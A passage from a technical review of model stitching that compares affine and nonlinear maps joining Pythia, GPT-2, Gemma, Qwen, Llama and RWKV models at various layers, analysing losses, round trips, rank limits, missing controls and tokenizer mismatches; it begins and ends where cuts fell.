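| GPT-2 small and medium | After 6 of 12 | After 10 of 24 | 0.50 and 0.42 | 768 and 1,024 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | After 20 of 26 | After 33 of 42 | 0.77 and 0.79 | 2,304 and 3,584 |

Only the Gemma join follows the rule of equal relative depth that Csordás and colleagues found in Qwen. For Pythia, the rule would put the join after six layers of the larger model instead of four. Chen and colleagues did not compare the losses of stitches at different layers, so better joins may exist.

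Results from image models are a reason to check whether a similarity measure picks good joins. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, took a small and a large image model that stitched well and tested which measures would have selected the joins that worked. CKA recovered 5.5% of them, direct matching of activations 33.3%, and a measure based on the predictions of small probes 88.9%. They did not test SVCCA.

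Chen and colleagues trained the stitches on activations from 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and tested them on the next 1,000 samples. Each training sample had up to 512 tokens, or 128 for Gemma, which gives up to 92 million training tokens for Pythia and GPT-2 and 23 million for Gemma. Even the widest map has over 6,000 tokens per input dimension, so the overfitting that affected the maps of Kotama and colleagues is not a concern here.

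### The stitched models against both parents

The table gives each stitched model's loss and the ratio of its perplexity to each parent's. Arrows point from the front model to the back model.

| Stitched model | Loss | Smaller parent's loss | Larger parent's loss | Perplexity ÷ smaller parent's | Perplexity ÷ larger parent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 3.99 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 1.48 | 2.34 |
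| Pythia 160M → 70M | 4.21 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 1.84 | 2.92 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 3.08 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 1.01 | 1.36 |
| GPT-2 medium → small | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 1.32 | 1.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 3.28 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.14 | 2.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B → 2B | 2.73 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 1.23 | 1.45 |

Chen and colleagues report these gaps as percentages of the back model's loss, so the stitch from Gemma 2B to 9B, which has 2.5 times the 9B model's perplexity, appears as a gap of 39%. The 9B model's loss is 0.16 lower than the 2B model's, and the stitch raises the loss above the 9B model's by nearly six times that amount.

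The best result comes from joining the first half of GPT-2 small to the last 14 layers of GPT-2 medium. Those 14 layers can evidently use the translated vectors, because they predict text as well as the small model's own last six layers do. Perhaps they do no better, despite coming from a larger model, because the first half of the small model has not computed what they would need.

Chen and colleagues conclude from these losses that prediction is "close to ground truth", and that models trained on the same data share features despite their different sizes. In the NeurIPS version, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) call the representation spaces "highly similar". On a poster, they write more cautiously that the map "mostly preserves" the prediction loss.

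Whether the losses are close depends on the baseline. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, and all the stitched models do far better than that, so a lot of usable information gets through. Compared with the smaller parent, which anyone could run without a stitch, the loss is close for GPT-2 small → medium and perhaps for Gemma 9B → 2B, but not for Gemma 2B → 9B, which has more than twice the perplexity of the 2B model alone.

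Five of the six stitched models perform clearly worse than their smaller parent. Chen and colleagues point out that the smaller, weaker model is a consistent bottleneck, but a bottleneck alone would only limit a stitched model to the smaller parent's level. The large-to-small stitches are the most puzzling because their vectors come from the better model. If the larger model's stream held everything the smaller model's later layers need, in a form that a matrix could extract, these stitches would at least match the smaller model.

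There are two plausible reasons they don't. The larger model may not have that information at the join, or may store it in a form that no affine map can convert. Or the translation may be nearly right, but the frozen layers may amplify its small errors, as Mai and colleagues suspect happened in their image models. The losses are consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, one could add random errors of the same size to the smaller model's own vectors and measure how much its loss rises.

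### Which direction works better

For Pythia and GPT-2, the small-to-large stitch has a lower loss than the large-to-small one. For Gemma, the large-to-small stitch has the lower loss, by 0.55. Earlier work on image models found small-to-large stitching more stable and more accurate, so Gemma looks like an exception. Sanyal and colleagues always put the smaller network first because of that earlier work.

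The position of the join may explain which direction works better. In all three families, the better direction is the one that runs more of the larger model's layers: 8 of 12 instead of 4 for Pythia, 14 of 24 instead of 10 for GPT-2, and 33 of 42 instead of 9 for Gemma. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a late join favours a large front model because the front model has done most of the processing by then. Repeating the Gemma experiment with a join near the middle would show whether the order of the sizes matters.

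Gemma 2B → 9B has other disadvantages. Its maps had a quarter as many training tokens, and very large activations may have distorted the squared-error fit. But the downward Gemma map has both disadvantages too and works much better, so they are unlikely to be the full explanation.

### What a round trip tests

Chen and colleagues also translated vectors from one model to the other and back, then let the original model finish.

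| Pair | A alone | A → B → A | B alone | B → A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.66 |

The A → B → A column shows that the two maps invert each other, which the third term of the loss trains them to do. The upward map takes A's vector to B's coordinates, the downward map immediately takes it back, and A's remaining layers then process it. Because none of B's layers run, the result is not strong evidence that the larger model can represent everything in the smaller one.

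Maps with no connection to B could pass the same test. Suppose the upward map copied the 512 numbers of Pythia-70M's stream into the first 512 of Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, and the downward map copied them back. The round trip would reproduce the stream exactly, even if Pythia-160M had random weights.

The actual maps also have to match B's vectors, but a round trip can still end close to the original vector. Suppose we take one number from each model, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the upward and downward maps are fitted separately, the best ones both multiply by 0.8. Each explains 64% of the variance in the other model's number, and a round trip multiplies the original by 0.64. With Chen and colleagues' loss and α = 1, both multipliers rise to about 0.96, so a round trip multiplies the original by about 0.92.

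| | Multiplier each way | R² of one-way translation | R² of round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| With the penalty | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

With the penalty, the round trip becomes almost lossless, although more than a third of the variance in each number still can't be predicted from the other. Without the penalty, it still scores well above the one-way translation.

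The published losses allow a direct comparison of the same kind. Pythia 160M → 70M and the round trip 70M → 160M → 70M both end with the same downward map and the same three layers of the 70M model, and differ only in what enters the map. The loss is 3.62 when the map receives an imitation of the 160M model's vector, built from the 70M model's own stream, and 4.21 when it receives the real vector. The imitation evidently carries information for the 70M model that the real vector lacks, or that the map can't extract from it. The corresponding losses are 3.07 and 3.35 for GPT-2, and 2.53 and 2.73 for Gemma. The evidence about shared features therefore comes from the one-way stitches, not the round trips.

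### The rank limit

An affine map from a narrower stream to a wider one can't vary its output in every direction of the wider one. For the Pythia pair, P↑ has 512 columns, one for each dimension of the smaller stream, so its outputs vary in at most 512 of the larger stream's 768 directions. In the other 256 or more directions, every token receives the same value, set by the constant b↑. The larger model's later layers therefore can't use what the model normally stores in those directions to distinguish tokens. GPT-2 medium also receives constants in at least 256 directions, and Gemma 2 9B in at least 1,280 of its 3,584.

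The downward map doesn't have this problem, because its output can vary in every direction of the narrow stream, but it does have to discard information. The round trip A → B → A can therefore be perfect in principle, while B → A → B can't.

The effect of the limit depends on what information the lost directions hold. Real activations concentrate most of their variance in a few directions, so a fitted map can discard low-variance ones. Losing 256 of 768 directions this way removes less than the third of the variance that would be lost if it were spread evenly. However, the discarded directions may still matter for prediction.

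The B → A → B trip gives a usable estimate because it maps the larger model's vectors down to the smaller model's width, then back up with the same map that the small-to-large stitch uses.

| Pair | Cost of B → A → B | Cost of A → B |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

Both penalties are increases over the larger model's loss. Since the rank limit applies equally to both, it can directly account for at most 0.15 of the 0.85 for Pythia, 0.04 of the 0.31 for GPT-2 and 0.30 of the 0.92 for Gemma. Most of the upward penalty must come from the difference between the smaller model's real vectors and the downward map's approximations of them. Chen and colleagues mention the rank limit as a partial explanation for why sparse autoencoders performed weakly when moved upward without further training, but it accounts for only a minor part of the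 upward penalty in next-token prediction.

### Larger models

The largest same-family maps from 2026 connect Qwen3 models. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, fitted ridge regressions between Qwen3-1.7B and three larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters, at about 70% of each model's depth. For two of the larger models, Vitenko scaled every vector to length 1 and measured the share of variance the maps explain on 10,000 new positions in web and chat text.

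| Prediction of the larger model's vector | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| From the 1.7B model, affine map | 0.437 | 0.500 |
| From the 1.7B model, affine map plus a nonlinear network | 0.465 | 0.512 |
| From the larger model itself, translated down and back up | 0.584 | 0.686 |

An affine map from the small model predicts about half of the variation in the larger one. Adding a nonlinear network improves the prediction only slightly, which suggests that a modest nonlinear map can recover little of the other half from the small model.

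The third row shows the same pattern as the correlation example. Vitenko fitted the upward and downward maps separately, without a penalty for failing to invert each other, and the round trip still scores well above the one-way map. But the round trip is far from lossless, which suggests that the penalty used by Chen and colleagues is much of the reason their round trips are nearly perfect.

Qwen3-30B-A3B and the 1.7B model both have a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, so unequal width cannot explain why the map misses half of the variance. This is consistent with the earlier stitches, where the rank limit had little effect.

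Vitenko did not run the larger models on translated vectors and measure their loss, so the results show linear predictability, not whether a stitched model works. The maps did transfer a steering vector to the larger models, but that doesn't require translating the complete residual stream.

Zhang and Xin did run the receiving model. Their failed join between two Pythia models shows that a stitch within a family can break down on hard questions even when losses on ordinary text are moderate.

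In a layer sweep, Gorbett and Jana found linear compatibility between independently trained models only in the last one or two layers. The stitch from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium is a counterexample within one family, because it joins the models near the middle.

Two other studies offer evidence on how much performance is lost by using only affine maps. *BridgeKV* (2026) translates the attention cache, which stores keys and values from earlier tokens, from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-1B. On questions about stories, linear maps scored 64.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. A small nonlinear network scored 64.8, and a linear map with a nonlinear correction scored 67.0. For image models, Mai and colleagues found that a small nonlinear network usually beat a linear stitch, but a more flexible stitch that let tokens interact often did worse than the small network.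 Neither study used the residual stream of a language model, but they suggest that a better map would recover part of the lost performance and that more flexibility does not always help.

### Controls

Chen and colleagues tested their stitches on held-out text and varied the inversion penalty. They also compared how well individual features transferred through their stitches and through a random stitch, which did much worse for most features. That comparison did not measure next-token loss, and several controls would make the losses easier to interpret.

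| Missing control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| An untrained front model | How much of the result depends on learned features |
| The average vector, or another token's vector, in place of the translated one | How much of the prediction depends on the translated content |
| Two models of the same size trained from different random starts | Whether size causes the penalty, or any two training runs would have it |
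| An affine map from the join straight to the output head | Whether the back model's layers add anything |
| Text from other domains | Whether the map works beyond web pages |

Testing an untrained front model matters most for the claim about shared features. Its stream still carries some information about the current token, which the back model could use to make crude predictions. If the penalty for stitching it were as high as in Bansal and colleagues' image networks, the moderate losses of stitches between trained models would be much better evidence that the two models have learned similar features.

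Similarity scores can't replace this control, because some are higher for untrained models than for trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, which come from different families. CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.8 for untrained versions. Procrustes similarity was about 0.12 with training and 0.95 without. A nearest-neighbour measure gave the expected order, with 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal in CKA and Procrustes similarity to a few very large activation dimensions in the trained models.

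The same-size control would be easy to run because the nine copies of Pythia-70M that McCann used already exist. The Pythia 70M → 160M stitch has a loss about 0.4 higher than the 70M model. If an affine stitch between two copies of Pythia-70M raised the loss by about as much, the difference in size would explain little of that penalty. An increase near zero would suggest that models of different sizes organize their streams differently.

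Chen and colleagues fitted and tested every map on OpenWebText, so results could also differ on other kinds of text. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), maps between 110 pairs of models had an average R² of about −0.6 on text domains left out of the fit, which is worse than predicting a constant. Those maps were fitted to prompts from eight other domains, and maps fitted to broader text might generalize better. Testing the Pythia and GPT-2 stitches on code or mathematics would show how much their losses depend on the text resembling OpenWebText.

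## Reading one model's final state with another model's output head

When a stitch comes after the front model's last layer, only the back model's output head is left to run. Gorbett and Jana tested such joins between separately trained models in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, a 2026 paper previously titled *Characterizing Linear Alignment Across Language Models*. Some pairs from different families answered multiple-choice questions well and wrote readable text, while others produced nonsense.

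### From paired tokens to generated text

Models from different families usually split text into different tokens, so Gorbett and Jana pair tokens by character position. They match each token of the front model with the first token of the back model that ends at the same character or later. For example, Qwen 2.5 splits 1234 into single digits, while Llama 3 splits it into 123 and 4 (Goddard and Fernandes Neto, 2025, *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*). With Qwen as the front model and Llama as the back model, this rule would match 1, 2 and 3 with 123, and 4 with 4.

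| Qwen token | Qwen has read | Paired Llama token | Llama has read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 123 | 123 |
| 2 | 12 | 123 | 123 |
| 3 | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| 4 | 1234 | 4 | 1234 |

In the first two rows, Llama has processed digits that Qwen has not, so even the best map can't reliably recover them. The opposite direction avoids this problem because it pairs Llama's token "123" with Qwen's token "3", by which point both models have processed the same text.

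A ridge regression maps the front model's states to the back model's, both taken after the final normalization. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 4,000 MMLU training questions gave 1.55 million token pairs. That is over 400 pairs for each of the 3,584 numbers in Qwen's state, so overfitting should be slight.

Gorbett and Jana chose 4,000 examples after a trial with another pair of models, in which the test loss barely improved beyond 1,000. The training loss in that trial rose as examples were added, as it normally does. They interpret the rise as overfitting, but overfitting makes the training loss low.

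To generate text, the front model processes the prompt, and the map translates its final state at the last token. The back model's frozen head then scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring token is added to the end of the text, and the front model processes the longer text.

### Answers and categories

On 100 MMLU test questions, Qwen with Llama's head got 70% right and Llama with Qwen's head got 58%. Guessing would give 25%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 60% to 78% and 48% to 67%, respectively. If the two results were independent samples, a gap of 12 points or more would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it is uncertain whether one pairing is better than the other.

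Gorbett and Jana also tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained a classifier on one model's vectors, froze it, and gave it translated vectors from another model. With maps fitted to the task's own training texts, accuracy on DBpedia, a topic-sorting task, started at about 99% and fell by at most 0.3 points in all five model pairs. On MNLI, which asks how two sentences are logically related, the accuracy of a classifier for a Mistral-based model fell from 87.9% to 78.5% when it received Qwen's translated vectors.

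Maps fitted to unrelated text, from Wikipedia and film reviews, did worse, with accuracy on DBpedia between 53.5% and 79.6%, depending on the pair. This loss of 20 to 46 points suggests that the choice of text matters a good deal, although Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task.

Classification is an easier test than text generation. A linear classifier uses at most 13 directions of the vector to tell DBpedia's 14 topics apart, while an output head has to rank over 100,000 tokens.

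### The quality of the text

GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored the generated text from 1 to 10. The table shows selected pairs. Exact match is the fraction of tokens that match at the same positions when both tokenizers process the same text.

| Front → back | Exact match | Score | Front model with its own head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 4.68 | |
| Qwen2.5-14B → Llama-3-8B | 0.925 | 4.43 | 6.65 |
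| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-14B | 0.925 | 4.31 | 7.05 |
| Mistral NeMo → Qwen2.5-14B | 0.672 | 4.13 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Apertus-8B | 0.672 | 3.94 | |
| Qwen2.5-14B → Mistral NeMo | 0.672 | 1.86 | 6.65 |
| Qwen3-4B → Gemma-3-12B | 0.227 | 1.68 | |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 1.83 | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Llama-3-8B | 0.925 | 1.18 | 4.00 |
| Gemma-3-270M → Gemma-3-27B | 1.000 | 1.06 | 3.40 |

Gorbett and Jana describe the good pairs as retaining 60% to 70% of normal quality. However, these pairs join two models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their text is only slightly better than that of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and scores 4.00 by itself.

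Human ratings showed the same pattern. People rated 200 responses from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced each one. Good pairs averaged 3.0, bad pairs 1.1, small models with their own heads 2.5 and large ones 4.5. The good pairs' lead of 0.5 over the small models is modest, because the ratings of the two groups had spreads of 0.7 and 0.8.

The published samples show typical faults. Llama-3-8B with the head of Qwen2.5-14B began a sensible answer about dogs' sense of smell but then got stuck repeating "highly specialized". Olmo-3-7B with Llama's head wrote "cats" as three separate fragments.

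### A new output head for the front model

The front model has finished all its computation before the map applies. If h is its final state, P and b are the map, and W_B is the back model's output head, the scores are

W_B (Ph + b) = (W_B P) h + W_B b

The product W_B P is a matrix with one row for each token in the back model's vocabulary. Together with the constant W_B b, it forms a new output head for the front model. The front model's own head, W_A, already turns h into good predictions, so for tokens in both vocabularies, the stitch works if W_B P is close to W_A, up to changes that raise or lower all scores equally.

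Such a map doesn't require paired text. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) adapt a method for recovering hidden prompts to a new model. They take the rows of one model's head that belong to shared tokens and use least squares to find the state that best reproduces the other model's outputs. The same algebra, applied to scores, gives a value of P from the two heads alone. If that P worked as well as the fitted map, the paired activations would add no evidence beyond the heads.

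A working stitch would still be evidence that the two heads organize the vocabulary similarly, giving high scores to the same groups of tokens in the same contexts, because an arbitrary head could not replace W_A. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 share about 110,000 tokens, and the score patterns Llama's head can produce over these tokens span only 4,096 dimensions. A random set of 4,096 directions would capture less than 4% of the squared length of a typical pattern from an unrelated head.

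Reading one model's final state with another model's output head is much weaker evidence of shared processing than joining the models at a middle layer. When Chen and colleagues joined GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, 14 layers of the larger model had to compute with the translated vectors. When the second model supplies only the output head, the front model could have computed its prediction in any way. Gorbett and Jana also interpret their result as compatibility between output spaces rather than evidence of shared reasoning, and their sweep over layers supports this.

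*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation* gives related evidence that a model can use another model's vocabulary without its layers. For each new token, Goddard and Fernandes Neto approximate the donor model's vector as a weighted sum of its vectors for up to 64 tokens that both models share. They then apply the same weights to the receiving model's vectors for those shared tokens to get the new token's vector. When Mistral NeMo received Llama 3's vocabulary this way, its MMLU accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 62.2%.

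However, MMLU is a lenient test of a new vocabulary. Setting all new tokens' vectors to zero still gave 58.5%, and in a 1B Llama model that received Qwen's vocabulary, zeros did as well as the fitted vectors. The questions and answer letters evidently consist mostly of shared tokens. This overlap probably also helped when Qwen and Llama were stitched together.

### Strong and weak front models

If the stitch only gives the front model a new output head, the stitched model's accuracy should be close to the front model's. Qwen with Llama's head scored 70%, which fits this, since Goddard and Fernandes Neto measured 72.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B itself, though under different test conditions. A sharper test would count how often the stitched model gives the front model's answer on questions that the two original models answer differently.

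The same reasoning explains why a strong back model can't make up for a weak front model. Gorbett and Jana report that strong-to-weak maps work substantially better than weak-to-strong ones, but their results for individual pairs seem to fit a minimum size for the front model better. The highest score came from a smaller model in front of a larger one, Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-14B, and Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B scored nearly the same in both directions. Every front model below 2 billion parameters failed, even when the two tokenizers were identical.

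Lack of ability can't fully explain failures this severe. Qwen2.5-0.5B's final state produces text that scores 4.00 when read with its own head, but 1.18 when read with Llama's. The rank limit can't explain the difference either, because the small model's own head has the same limit.

A more likely cause is that ridge regression fits the back model's states instead of preserving the front model's predictions. Suppose a common filler word normally scores 2 points higher than a rarer word, and Llama's state adds 3 points to the rarer word wherever it fits, so the rarer word wins by 1. If the small model has an equally strong signal that correlates with Llama's at only 0.6, the best least-squares prediction adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points, and the filler word wins by 0.2. These errors would accumulate as the model continues from its own bad text.

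The perplexity figures are compatible with this explanation. Perplexity rose by an average of 26% for pairs of 7–8B models and 37% for smaller-to-larger pairs, a much narrower gap than the one in text quality. However, each average covers only three or four pairs. Training the map on next-token loss would test the explanation directly.

The predictions of small and large models may also differ too much for any good linear map to exist. In synthetic experiments, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations and, by the measure in their 2025 paper, more similar output distributions.

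### Why the tokenizers matter

Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters each, exact match correlated with text quality at 0.898. Vocabulary overlap, measured as shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens in the two vocabularies, correlated with text quality at 0.822.

The correlation mostly reflects a gap between the successful and failed pairs. Among the 11 successful pairs that Gorbett and Jana list, exact match and score correlate at only about 0.38, though selecting pairs by their score lowers the figure. Six of the seven failures they list among larger models have Gemma 3 or Mistral-7B as the back model. The list contains no pair of large Gemma models, so something else about Gemma could explain its failures. Stitching Gemma-3-12B to Gemma-3-27B would distinguish between the two explanations.

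Three pairs in the table have the same exact match of 0.672 but very different results. Mistral NeMo → Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.13, and the reverse scored 1.86. The tokenizer can't be why Qwen2.5-14B fails with NeMo's head, because Qwen2.5-7B worked with the head of Apertus-8B, whose vocabulary is almost identical to NeMo's. These results conflict with the paper's statement that failures have an exact match of at most 0.24.

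Qwen and Llama match closely because their vocabularies have a common origin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens from OpenAI's tiktoken library plus 28,000 new ones, and *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) identifies the older part as GPT-3.5's. Qwen's developers started from the same OpenAI vocabulary, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). The success of this pair is therefore weak evidence that the method would work between models whose developers built their tokenizers separately.

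The identifiability theorem of Roeder and colleagues requires two models to give equal probabilities to the same tokens, which is a reason to expect trouble when tokenizers differ. Sharing many tokens does not meet this requirement. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B share roughly 10,500 tokens, based on the published overlap of 0.061. That is more than twice the width of either model's state, but the stitch between them still failed.

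Reading one model's final state with another model's output head is difficult because the same token can stand for different continuations in the two models. Suppose both models assign a probability of 0.1 to "unlike" as the next word, 0.3 to "unbelievable" and 0.2 to "very". Model A has a single token for "unbelievable" but starts "unlike" with the token "un". Model B starts both words with "un". The token "un" then has a probability of 0.1 in A and 0.4 in B, so it is half as likely as "very" in A and twice as likely in B.

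No linear map can correct this exactly in every context. Final states determine the logarithms of probability ratios, and B's probability for "un" is the sum of two probabilities that A assigns separately. The logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the separate logarithms, so two models could assign the same probability to every text and still have final states that are not linearly related.

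Numbers give the clearest practical example of the harm from mismatched tokenizers. When Mistral NeMo, which splits numbers into single digits, was given Llama 3's vocabulary, which does not, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.9% to 14.6%. When Goddard and Fernandes Neto gave NeMo's vocabulary to Qwen 2.5 7B, which also uses single digits, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 78.0%. A stitch between Qwen and Llama may have a similar weakness in arithmetic, but a multiple-choice test that asks only for the answer's letter would not reveal it.

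## Stitching different families at intermediate layers

A stitch at the output head leaves the back model almost nothing to compute. If the join moves to the middle, the back model's remaining layers must process the translated vectors. Two projects from 2026 tried this with models from different families. The stitched models worked but were weaker than the better original. In both projects, the main connector was a small nonlinear network rather than an affine map.

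### A recurrent model and a transformer

Kotama and colleagues joined RWKV-4-Raven-7B to Tulu-Pythia-6.9b (RWKV and Pythia from here on). Pythia is a transformer, so it stores keys and values for every earlier token. RWKV is a recurrent model, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it at each token.

This pair is favourable for stitching because the models have the same depth, width and tokenizer and share much of their training data. Both were trained on the Pile, and their later instruction training used some of the same datasets. Success with this pair is therefore weak evidence that stitching would work between models with different tokenizers or training data.

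The connector, called a shared-latent adapter, has an encoder E and a decoder D for each model. The encoder turns a standardized stream vector x into a shared vector z, and the decoder turns z back into a stream vector. For models A and B,

z_A = LayerNorm(E_A(x_A)), z_B = LayerNorm(E_B(x_B))

L = MSE(D_A(z_A + noise), x_A) + MSE(D_B(z_B + noise), x_B) + MSE(z_A, z_B)

The first two terms train each model's encoder and decoder to reconstruct that model's own vectors. The third pulls the two models' shared vectors for the same token closer together. No term compares a translated vector with its target. To translate from RWKV to Pythia, the adapter applies RWKV's encoder and then Pythia's decoder, which works only if the third term has made the shared vectors nearly interchangeable.

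The noise prevents a trivial solution in which the encoders make the third term small by shrinking the differences between tokens until z is almost constant, and the decoders magnify those differences again. Noise obscures differences that small, so the reconstruction fails.

One adapter serves all 32 layers, and only the means and standard deviations used for standardizing differ between layers. It has 268.5 million parameters, 1.9% of the two models' total. Its training data came from about 232,000 tokens of Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. The table gives R² on other Alpaca text.

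| How the target vector is predicted | Pythia's vector | RWKV's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, from the other model, all 32 layers | 0.559 | 0.590 |
| Adapter, from the other model, five layers | 0.558 | 0.576 |
| Affine map, from the other model, same five layers | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Adapter, from the target model's own vector, all 32 layers | 0.711 | 0.695 |

In the last row, the adapter loses about 30% of the variance even though the model does not change. Kotama and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but the noise is a likely contributor. The part of the shared vector that varies between tokens has an average variance of 0.35 per dimension, and the noise has a variance of 0.16, so the encoder may do best by dropping weak directions entirely.

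The affine map reaches 87% and 93% of the adapter's score, so most of what the adapter can predict is linear. But even a higher R² doesn't guarantee a working model, as Zhang and Xin's failed join showed.

### Accuracy at different joining points

The stitched models answered 2,376 school science questions from ARC-Easy and 1,000 science questions from SciQ. Most questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The model's answer is the option with the highest average log-probability per token. Each cell gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, then SciQ. Pythia alone scores 65.3% and 81.0%, and RWKV alone scores 61.8% and 67.0%.

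| Layers before the join | RWKV → Pythia | Pythia → RWKV | RWKV, own vector reconstructed | Pythia, own vector reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6 / 70.9 | 62.2 / 69.2 | 62.8 / 68.5 | 62.2 / 74.8 |
| 9 | 59.0 / 67.7 | 57.3 / 64.6 | 59.8 / 66.7 | 62.7 / 74.8 |
| 17 | 48.6 / 54.5 | 57.5 / 68.0 | 54.8 / 59.8 | 57.4 / 71.1 |
| 25 | 47.0 / 51.1 | 59.6 / 69.9 | 52.2 / 57.9 | 59.4 / 70.1 |

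Every stitched model did far better than guessing and significantly worse than Pythia. Only the RWKV → Pythia model joined after five layers significantly beat RWKV, and only on SciQ. When Kotama and colleagues summed the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, that model fell 2.7 points below RWKV.

In the last two columns, which control for damage done by the adapter itself, a single model's vector passes through its own encoder and decoder, and the same model continues. With the join after 17 or 25 layers, RWKV's remaining layers did better on Pythia's translated vectors than on RWKV's own reconstructed ones, by 2.7 and 7.4 points on ARC-Easy and by 8.2 and 12.0 on SciQ. The decoder and the remaining layers are the same in both cases, so the advantage must come from Pythia's part of the computation, and useful information evidently survives the translation.

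Some of this advantage may come from Pythia's instruction data, which covers tasks including ARC and SciQ. Kotama and colleagues found 19 ARC-Easy and 4 SciQ test questions word for word in that data, but leaving them out changed accuracy by at most 0.22 points.

A separate control, early exit, applies the logit lens to one of Pythia's earlier layers. For Pythia → RWKV, it shows how much of the answer is readable before any RWKV layers run. The table also includes results for an affine map fitted separately at each join.

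| Pythia layers | Early exit | Affine map, then RWKV | Adapter, then RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.8 / 30.5 | 60.2 / 69.6 | 62.2 / 69.2 |
| 9 | 29.7 / 33.0 | 56.0 / 68.0 | 57.3 / 64.6 |
| 17 | 40.6 / 50.1 | 57.5 / 69.6 | 57.5 / 68.0 |
| 25 | 57.5 / 69.4 | 59.2 / 68.2 | 59.6 / 69.9 |

The join after 17 layers is the most informative of the four, because RWKV's remaining 15 layers raise accuracy by about 17 points on each test. When the join comes after 25 layers, RWKV's remaining layers add nothing significant, so that join's good score is not evidence that they do anything useful with the translated vector. When it comes after five layers, RWKV runs 27 of its own layers and scores about as well as it does alone, so it may need little from Pythia beyond the identity of the recent tokens.

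However, early exit is a weak baseline because it uses no map. A tuned lens on Pythia would probably recover more from its middle layers, and comparing against it would better show how much RWKV's layers contribute.

The affine map did about as well as the adapter from Pythia to RWKV, but 8 to 23 points worse from RWKV to Pythia. Joined after 17 layers, the RWKV-to-Pythia model with an affine map scored only 34.8% on ARC-Easy and 35.9% on SciQ. Kotama and colleagues do not attribute the difference between the maps to nonlinearity, because the maps also differ in their training objective and data. The affine map may do worse in this direction because Pythia needs accurate massive activations at the first token to form its attention sinks, whereas RWKV has no such attention. Inserting Pythia's own vector at the first token would test this.

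The stitched models offer little practical benefit so far. A Pythia → RWKV model with five Pythia layers needs 84.4% less memory for keys and values than Pythia does, but RWKV alone needs none and is about as accurate.

### Performance on Wikipedia text

The adapter learned only from Alpaca, and the stitched models did much worse on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives perplexity on 512-token texts for models joined after five layers.

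| Model | Alpaca | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV alone | 3.42 | 11.33 |
| Pythia alone | 5.19 | 16.22 |
| RWKV → Pythia, adapter | 6.40 | 93.87 |
| Pythia → RWKV, adapter | 3.85 | 45.00 |
| Pythia → RWKV, affine map fitted to each kind of text | 3.86 | 21.73 |

On Alpaca, Pythia → RWKV has 1.13 times the perplexity of RWKV. On WikiText, the ratio is 4 with the adapter but only 1.9 with an affine map fitted to about 40,000 other WikiText tokens. Much of the loss on WikiText therefore comes from the adapter's narrow training data, and a simple map can recover that part. For RWKV → Pythia, the refitted affine map was no better than the adapter at any join, so the stitched model's failure may have a different cause.

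The Alpaca figures overstate how well all the models perform. Both original models were trained on Alpaca or closely related data, and familiar text is easier to continue from an imprecise vector.

### A layer sweep that found nothing in the middle

Gorbett and Jana report results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B that seem to contradict these findings. They fitted affine maps between the two models at several depths and counted correct answers to 100 MMLU questions.

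| Position of the map | Qwen → Llama | Llama → Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| After a quarter, half or three quarters of the layers | 0% | 0% |
| Before the last layer | 67% | 0% |
| After the last layer | 70% | 58% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility exists only at the top of the network. Two details of the experiment decide whether that follows.

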